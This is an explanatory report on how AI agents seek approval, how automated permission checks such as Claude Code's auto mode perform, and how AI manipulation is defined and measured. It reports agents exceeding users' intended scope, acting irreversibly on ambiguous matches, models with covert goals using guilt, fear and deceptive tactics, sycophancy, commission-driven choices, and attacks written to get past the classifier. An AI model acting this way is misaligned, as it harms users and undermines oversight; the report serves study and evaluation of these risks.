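Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

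Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

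| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the check, 943 of them would have been stopped, or 89.6 per cent. The check alone would have stopped 89.0 per cent, so adding the person raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

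The testers also rarely blocked the commands that the check missed. They blocked only 6 of those 116 commands (5 per cent), compared with 137 of the 937 that the check caught (15 per cent). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

These results should be treated with caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and someone whose own files were at risk might look harder. Each tester saw one blatant danger, the kind auto mode is designed to catch. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in this study, and a reviewer can catch more bad requests just by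 refusing more requests overall.

Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also wrote synthetic attacks to get past the check, and the share that succeeded fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

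Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most of its Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study shows that people are bad at spotting a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. This doesn't settle whether a check should decide for them, since people may be entitled to make a decision even if they would make it badly.

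### What the automated check can see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which some actions run without any check. These include reading files and editing files inside the project folder, where programmers can usually review and reverse a change. A second language model, called a classifier, checks everything else, such as shell commands and messages to outside services. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reasons at length before making a final decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the person.

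The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removed the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier can't check where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

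In Anthropic's first evaluation, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

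### Why another test found 81 per cent misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reported that it missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but not its limits, for chores such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agent made 253 changes in response.

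Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never checked. About 37 per cent of the changes were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. But these unchecked actions don't explain most of the gap. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 32 per cent of the good ones.

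The larger difference is in what made an action wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was clear from the command itself. In the stress test, whether deleting a file was acceptable might depend on whether it belonged to the user or a colleague, and the request might not specify whose files to delete. Ji and colleagues therefore say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent.

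A later rerun of the same 128 tasks supports this explanation. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents, each with its own automated check. The checks approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help, because even a stronger model can't know a rule that nobody has stated.

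Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as deleting only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one component. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67–92 per cent, depending on the product, to 8–26 per cent. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

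These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits in advance, which people rarely do, though they often know a limit once somebody asks about it. The automated check is better than people at spotting blatant danger but poor at guessing unstated limits. Showing the user a command and asking for a yes is therefore the wrong question, because it relies on the user to spot danger instead of to supply the limits.

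### Would plainer prompts be enough?

The household agent could at least describe its actions in ordinary words. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

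One group in Yan's study approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. That is far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, so they had little time to grow tired, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, which gave them reason to stay alert. Even so, about a third of the participants let the agent read recent bank transactions that it didn't need. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but may have been welcome.

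For a second group, a model approved 8 of the routine actions and referred the other 10 actions to the person, including all 7 that overreached. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions. There was no sign that removing easy prompts made people more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent in the group that judged every action. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than that group. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

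Yan's study doesn't establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Some joined this group after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar when they were excluded. The household agent's principal has also told it to ask before deleting anything. That instruction prevents deletion without consent, but otherwise it only postpones the decision until the principal may be busier and the agent has already proposed an answer.

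### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who have used an agent for months often supervise it differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

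Anthropic interprets the data to mean that people move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data fit this account, but they also fit others. For example, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. A higher rate of interruptions also doesn't show that people interrupt at the right moments.

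Interrupting the agent also works better for programming than for many household errands. A coding agent may work for half an hour on files that its user can restore, whereas a text to a friend takes a second to send and can't be taken back. The household agent's principal could reasonably watch it sort newsletters and stop it if it went wrong, but couldn't supervise its messages or payments that way.

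The study also found that people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct something (32 per cent of interruptions). When the agent stopped of its own accord, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself sorted these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right times. Still, many of the interruptions supplied information that the agent might have obtained earlier with a well-timed question.

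### Agents that act without mentioning a doubt

An agent can't ask a useful question unless it notices that it is unsure. Most of the models Sturgeon and colleagues tested for HumanAgencyBench rarely asked about a crucial detail the user had left out. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the request sounds complete and the ambiguity appears only when the agent looks something up.

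In the main example, someone tells an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent's search returns one booking but reports that two match. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 23 of 36 earlier agents took the irreversible action in more than half of their runs. When the search listed both records, only 6 did. Most of the agents could report the number of matches when asked separately, so they had the information but acted anyway.

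Newer models largely avoid this problem. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked up the second record and never acted before asking. In one run, Opus listed the route, date and fare of each reservation, explained that cancelling was permanent, and asked, "Which one should I cancel?" But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, the same three models had no reason to ask, and they acted in at least 93 per cent of runs.

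Such gaps can lead an agent to change the wrong person's account. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, and had the shop's search return that customer first. Earlier agents made this mistake in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without having questioned whether the account was the right one. Two of the newest models made it in about one in five. The researchers prevented these errors by making the search tool return an account only after the user had given a matching street address. With this change, the agents completed about as many tasks as they had before the second customer was added.

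Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on an assumption only if its searches show that the assumption is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. Agents did poorly on the last condition. When the researchers gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, those that had held back acted more often. But 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs.

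Adding one cautionary line to the agent's instructions, limiting it to what the user's words authorised, cut the rate of acting on an uncertain match from 54 to 9 per cent. It also made most agents much less likely to act when only one record matched and there was nothing to clarify. If an agent asks about everything, users will again tire of approval requests.

Users can help by stating their assumptions. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete a folder, but the record showed that it contained a file. Otherwise reliable agents went ahead in 67 per cent of runs on tasks of this type. When the user added that the folder was empty, the figure fell to 28 per cent, apparently because the agents then checked the claim.

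### Moving the question to the plan

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. These figures are observational, and the gap may partly reflect other differences. Agents tend to write plans for larger tasks, where there is more to get wrong, and sending back a plan takes little effort. Still, the figures show that people who approve nearly every command haven't stopped exercising judgement altogether.

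People improve plans as well as reject them. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a new plan-review tool with a coding agent's built-in plan mode, in 16 sessions each. Participants started 21 rounds of revision with each tool and made 137 interventions, such as asking for more detail or endorsing part of a proposal. A plan also lets someone reject a whole approach. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* use tools that make it hard to distinguish "don't read my password file" from "don't try anything that needs my password".

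Approving a plan protects the person only if the agent follows it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. In a travel task, for example, its activity list gave 4 July as the start date while the screen showed 9 July. Separate software should therefore compare each action with the approved plan, as the custodian described earlier would, and ask the person again if an action differs from it.

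The evidence suggests that an agent should ask for approval rarely, because people become less vigilant as prompts accumulate. How rarely depends on the disruption of interrupting someone compared with the expected harm of guessing wrong. The evidence also suggests that questions should be about the person's aims and what is at stake, which the agent and the automated check can't work out for themselves. Where possible, the agent should ask about the plan, and it should state what it is unsure of.

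The answer must also be able to settle the agent's doubt. In the shop experiment, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't have shown which of the two accounts was right, and none followed an answer that identified the right one.

The household agent's prompts could change as follows.

| Usual prompt | Better question |
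|---|---|
| "Delete message 48213?" (then the same for 211 more) | "I'd like to move 212 adverts to the trash, where you can recover them for 30 days. I've left out 11 emails from the school because I can't tell which ones you still need. Shall I move the 212?" |
| "Pay £184 to the airline?" | "Your flight was cancelled. The 5 pm gets you home for dinner and costs £184. The 9 pm costs £144. I don't know if anyone is expecting you tonight. Is being home for dinner worth £40 more?" |
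| "Send this message to Sam?" | "You have two Sams: the plumber and a colleague. I think you mean the plumber, because he's due on Friday. The message says where the spare key is. Which Sam should get it?" |

With the inbox question, the person makes one decision instead of 212. The batch also leaves out the uncertain emails, so a hasty yes can't delete the one with the school's deadline. The person still has to trust the agent that the 212 emails are adverts, so they should be able to open the list, and their approval should cover only the emails on it.

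Before paying, an agent usually asks the person to confirm a price, which they will probably do if it looks reasonable. By then the agent has already decided how much dinner matters. It should let the person decide that, by asking a question they can answer without knowing anything about fares. If the calendar would show that guests are coming at seven, the agent should check there instead of asking.

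The message to Sam resembles the Sophia Silva case. A person asked "Send this message to Sam?" will think of the Sam they meant and say yes, and the agent may then text the location of the spare key to the other Sam. Naming both Sams lets the person answer in one word, and mentioning the key gives them a reason to read the question before answering.

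## Freedom from manipulation: definition and measurement

The wording of a question can steer the answer. When the household agent asks about the cancelled flight, it could describe the £184 option as "home for dinner" and the £144 option as "a late, tiring arrival", and most people would probably pay the extra £40. Both descriptions could be true, and the person would still make the choice themselves. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

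### Manipulation and other kinds of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, nudging and coercion, and treats deception as one form of manipulation. The table applies these distinctions to the household agent renewing the home insurance.

| Influence | How it works | What the agent might do |
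|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives the person facts and reasons that they can examine | Points out that policy B covers flooding and that the house is beside a river |
| Nudging | Changes how the options are arranged but leaves them all open | Lists policy B first |
| Coercion | Forcibly narrows the person's choices | Refuses to renew anything except policy B on the day the cover runs out |
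| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Says that the insurer has withdrawn policy A |
| Manipulation without deception | Gets round or weakens the person's reasoning | Shows someone who lives on a hill picture after picture of flooded kitchens |

Nudging is the hardest of these to tell apart from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who quotes a 90 per cent survival rate because patients are less likely to agree if they hear about a 10 per cent death rate. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to frame the odds one way or the other, but having to choose a framing doesn't justify every choice. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, yet that doesn't excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door. The household agent has to list some policy first,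 but it still needs a good reason for the order it picks.

### Three accounts of manipulation

**Hidden influence.** *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The definition is relevant to an agent that has read years of someone's mail and knows such weaknesses, for example that the person spends more when tired.

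Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, although he has hidden nothing. Klenk also points out that, if manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether an agent had manipulated someone would then depend on how alert that person was, and governments might respond by educating the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

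**Faulty mental states.** Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. The pictures of flooded kitchens are manipulative by this definition because they produce a fear that doesn't suit the situation of someone whose house is on a hill.

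This account does not easily cover nagging, since people can give in to it without any mistaken belief or emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended the account by also counting it as a mistake to give in against one's own better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not yet clear whether other philosophers will be convinced. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. If an agent sincerely overestimates the risk of flooding and frightens the person, it has manipulated them by an objective standard but not by its own.

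**Carelessness about reasons.** Klenk defines manipulation by two conditions.

1. The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring it about.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A car salesman who sincerely believes that a customer needs the car still meets the second condition if he chooses his pitch only because it sells. The definition is deliberately broad and also covers parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining. Klenk thinks such manipulation is often permissible, so an act that is manipulative in his sense is not necessarily wrong.

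### Guilt, flattery and a missing option

Three cases show where the accounts differ.

- The person has asked for a reminder to take a tablet each evening. When they ignore one, the agent writes, "Think what it would do to your daughter if you ended up in hospital."
- The person asks the agent to look over a dull email to a neighbour. The agent calls it warm and beautifully judged, and the person is pleased.
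- The person asks which flights would get them home tonight. The agent describes two accurately and leaves out a third that is cheaper and earlier.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt about the tablet | No, if the pressure is obvious | Yes, if the guilt is out of proportion | Yes, if the agent used guilt only because it works |
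| Pleasing flattery | Yes, if the person can't tell that it serves some other aim | Yes, if the email doesn't deserve the praise | Yes, if the agent would have praised any email to please them |
| The missing flight | Yes, if the agent is exploiting the person's trust | Yes, if the agent wants them to think the list is complete | Yes, if the agent is steering them to another flight |

The guilt case is awkward because the message may be good for the person, who did ask for help. But they asked for a reminder, not to be made to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified on balance, but it would still have been better to find another way. The household agent can easily do so by asking whether the person meant to skip the tablet.

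The accounts differ most clearly on flattery when the praise happens to be deserved. If the email really is well judged, the praise gives the person a true belief and no faulty mental state. On Klenk's account, the agent has still manipulated them if it would have said the same about a terrible email.

The accounts agree that leaving a flight off the list can be manipulation if the agent does it deliberately, but not if its search failed to find the flight. In both cases the person doesn't see the option, so an agent that isn't sure its list is complete should tell them.

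The biased writing assistant described earlier, which shifted its users' opinions about social media, is a similar case. Most users didn't notice the bias, so the hidden-influence account fits if someone built it in to exploit them. Klenk's account fits if someone wanted to change users' opinions and didn't care whether the suggestions gave good reasons. If the same bias had come from training data, without anyone trying to influence users, it would be hard to call manipulation on any of the three accounts, though users' opinions might shift just as much.

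Klenk's account is practical for developers because they can change the reasons and see whether the model changes what it writes, even though they can't directly check whether it "cares" about revealing reasons.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm someone. Process harm comes from the attempt to subvert their reasoning, and every case of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. For example, using guilt to get someone to take a pill they need causes process harm but no outcome harm.

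Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The ban also requires a forbidden kind of influence, such as subliminal or purposefully deceptive techniques or the exploitation of a vulnerability. The harm condition probably excludes all three cases above, unless the missing flight was very expensive. It would probably also exclude an agent that manipulated someone into spending an extra £2 on each of a hundred purchases, unless a regulator added the losses together.

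Some threshold makes sense because, on a definition as broad as Klenk's, parents manipulate all the time, and no law could sensibly forbid all of it. Still, a person can reasonably expect an agent that works for them to do better than the legal minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since this view would make beneficial manipulation entirely innocent.

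### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, measured both kinds of harm in a study published in March 2026. They ran nine experiments testing Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others, in two groups, talked for at least five turns to the model, which had a covert goal of moving them to one side. In one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it.

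- **Public policy.** Participants considered a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus in their chosen mix.
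- **Health.** They chose between two fictitious supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

A second language model searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first model was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal.

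These rates are less precise than they look. The judging model labelled about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly, but its labels matched those of lay raters on only 57 per cent of a deliberately difficult set. The lay raters' labels were not a reliable standard either, because experts' labels matched the model's slightly more than they matched the lay raters'.

To measure success, the researchers compared each group's odds of an outcome with the odds among people who read the cards. In finance, 316 people in the group with manipulation instructions strengthened their existing view and 328 didn't, for odds of 0.96. Among card readers, the numbers were 99 and 489, for odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model with manipulation instructions and the second is for the model with only the goal.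 A dagger marks results that were statistically compatible with no difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Committed money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

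In public policy and finance, the model moved opinions more than the cards, but its effects on behaviour were smaller. In health, the model given only the goal did worse than the cards, strengthening the views of 50 per cent of the people who already leaned its way or were neutral, compared with 58 per cent for the cards.

The health cards seem to explain much of this. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, and they strengthened far more people's views than the finance cards did (58 per cent against 17). When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened the views of 59 per cent of people in health and 49 per cent in finance, so it was still persuasive on health. But participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on health topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training in this area may have made it follow its instructions more closely.

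Results also varied by country. For example, participants in India were more likely than the others to act or commit money in the health and public policy experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Test results from one country might therefore not hold in another.

### Why more tactics didn't mean more success

In public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but outcomes didn't differ significantly between the two groups. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources.

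One explanation is that ordinary arguments did most of the persuading. Earlier research that Akbulut and colleagues cite found that the amount of factual information in a model's answers did more to persuade people than personalisation or a larger model. Heavy-handed appeals may also put people off, or the model may have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't randomly assign individual tactics. They also didn't correct the correlations for the number they tested.

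*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points the other way, but its users were simulated. It tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios about subjects such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation tactics. Higher total scores went with much lower resistance from the simulated user, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence correlated most closely with low resistance. Rarer tactics, such as inventing facts or claiming false authority, went with the largest drop in resistance per point.

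The results from real people deserve more weight here because a simulated user may give in where a person would get annoyed, and some of the correlation may reflect one model's predictions of what would work. CogManip is more useful for comparing models, although developers have since released newer ones. Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 out of 150 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower than those four despite being about as capable, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

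### Told to persuade, or told to help

The DeepMind study shows that a model given a goal to promote will sometimes use manipulative tactics without being asked to, and that talking to it can change people's minds more than reading one-sided cards. Many people also didn't realise what it was doing. In conversations about public policy, participants rated the model given only a goal an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering a "balanced and objective perspective".

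But the 8.8 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often a household agent would manipulate someone, because that agent is instructed to help. The nearest evidence comes from a side test with simulated users. When the researchers told the model to help someone reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had a covert goal and 64.5 per cent when it was also told to manipulate. Some of that 1.9 per cent may be false alarms, because casting doubt on other sources made up a larger share of the tactics than in the other groups, and a helpful assistant should sometimes do that.

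The 1.9 per cent could also be too low, because the eight tactics don't include flattery or leaving out an option. Of the three cases above, the judge looked only for guilt. An agent also has less need to persuade, since it decides which flights the person sees and can often act without discussing it with them. The experiments also didn't cover months of contact, or a model that had read the person's mail.

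An agent's instructions affect how manipulative it is, at least for some models. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03. When they told it to push a particular outcome or keep the user talking, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 barely changed under either instruction. A company that can edit an agent's instructions can therefore make some agents more manipulative without retraining them. A later section discusses companies that have a commercial reason to do this.

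### Training on users' approval

An agent can also learn to please people without being told to. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, so if users like flattery and good advice equally, both earn the same reward. This resembles the carelessness Klenk describes, except that it arises in training and no one has to intend it.

In 2024, one group of researchers studied part of this problem, sycophancy, by testing whether models sacrificed accuracy to agree with users' beliefs. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) warn in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that training on preferences can reward sycophancy, which reinforces what users already think and may make them more dependent on the AI. They add that users find this influence especially hard to recognise because it doesn't come from an explicitly malicious instruction.

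Newer evidence suggests that the incentive is real. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. In CogManip, sycophantic feedback was among the three most common tactics across the 13 models. No model flatly denied a fact or kept insisting on a falsehood in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think that safety training penalises such blatant tactics, so models use subtler ones.

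Neither result proves that training on approval caused the behaviour. Proving this would require comparing the same model before and after such training, with everything else held constant. Approval could also be reasonable to train on if users gave it later. Someone who rates the insurance advice after making a claim knows much more than someone who rates it on the spot.

### An interface that reveals the tactics

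Warning people while an agent is manipulating them may protect them. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and then a small tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could open a reply to see the phrase that used the tactic highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 used the same chatbot without any of this.

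People without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting. People with the labels moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount. Few challenged the chatbot's motives. People disputed the content of its advice about six times as often, and in 40 per cent of their messages they didn't resist.

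The effect is large, but every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. No group saw labels on an honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether DISARM helped people recognise manipulation or simply made them distrust whatever it labelled. The researchers also chose topics on which people had been easy to persuade in earlier work, so the benefit may be smaller on other topics.

A bigger obstacle is that the labels came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and aim it would use, and the interface displayed them. A provider that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to display that plan. Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, but their classifier's agreement with human annotators was close to chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. DISARM therefore works only if the model cooperates,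 so it fails the test proposed earlier for controls on an agent.

### What a developer can test before release

A developer can test for the behaviour that worries all sides without settling the philosophical dispute. In many cases, changing the person's reasons and keeping everything else the same is enough.

The tester can check for flattery by giving the household agent a good email and a bad one and comparing the praise. To check for appeals to guilt, the tester can add a note that the doctor has stopped the tablets. If the agent still mentions the daughter, the appeal was not about the person's health. To check for omissions, the tester can include a flight that is clearly best by the person's own criteria and count how often the agent shows it. The tester would need the log of tool calls, as well as the answer, to tell whether the agent found that flight and left it out or never found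 it.

The tester should run the same tasks under three different instructions: to help the person, to favour one option, and to keep the person using the product. The rate of manipulation under the first instruction matters for ordinary use, while the rates under the other two show how easily someone could get the agent to manipulate its user. Running the tests before and after each round of training on approval would also show whether that training increased manipulation.

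Scripted tests can't measure outcomes, so some tests need real people, in the countries where they will use the agent and on the subjects they will use it for. The one-sided cards in the DeepMind design show whether a conversation is more persuasive than other one-sided material, but not how far it moves people from the choice they would make when well informed. To measure that, tests should add a group that gets balanced information. It would also help to ask participants a few weeks later whether they stand by their choice.

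An automated judge can do most of the counting, but people should check it on difficult cases, and its list of tactics should include flattery and omission. The sample must also be large enough. If a tester finds no manipulation in *n* independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean replies, that limit is 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that sends 50 messages a day would send a manipulative one every two days on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean replies, assuming the judge misses no manipulation.

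## When someone else pays or persuades the agent

Suppose the person asks the household agent to buy a kettle. Two would suit them equally well, and the agent buys the one that costs $15 more because its maker pays the provider a commission. The person has a clear complaint, because the agent was supposed to be choosing for them. But a test for manipulative language would find nothing, because the agent hasn't flattered or frightened anyone and the person never discussed the options with it.

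An agent's choices can come to serve someone other than the person it acts for in two ways. A company can pay the agent's provider, which creates a conflict of interest because what earns the provider money may differ from what is good for the person. A counterparty can also influence the agent without paying the provider, by writing text for the agent to read, such as a product description worded to appeal to language models. The person can then end up with the wrong product even if the provider is entirely loyal.

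### The duty of loyalty

Estate agents and lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* says most people assume that AI agents work for them too, even when the company controlling the agent makes money in ways that conflict with their interests. The conflict is sharpest when the shop or platform supplies the agent, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* compares to renting shoes at a bowling alley.

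In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) compare the legal idea of an agent with the one in computer science. A standard textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its "performance measure". The definition doesn't specify whose interests the measure should reflect, so if the measure included the kettle maker's commission, buying the more expensive kettle would be rational. Desai and Riedl conclude that current computer science leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest, and that developers should account for both in the goals they train models to pursue.

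They use agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. They don't want courts to treat software as if it were a human agent. The technical approach works well for the duty to stay within one's authority, which the narrow credentials described earlier can enforce.

Loyalty is harder to enforce than a spending limit. A shop's server can check that the agent is allowed to spend $60, but it can't determine why the agent chose a $50 kettle over a $35 one. Legal penalties deter only the agent's provider, because the agent itself has nothing to lose.

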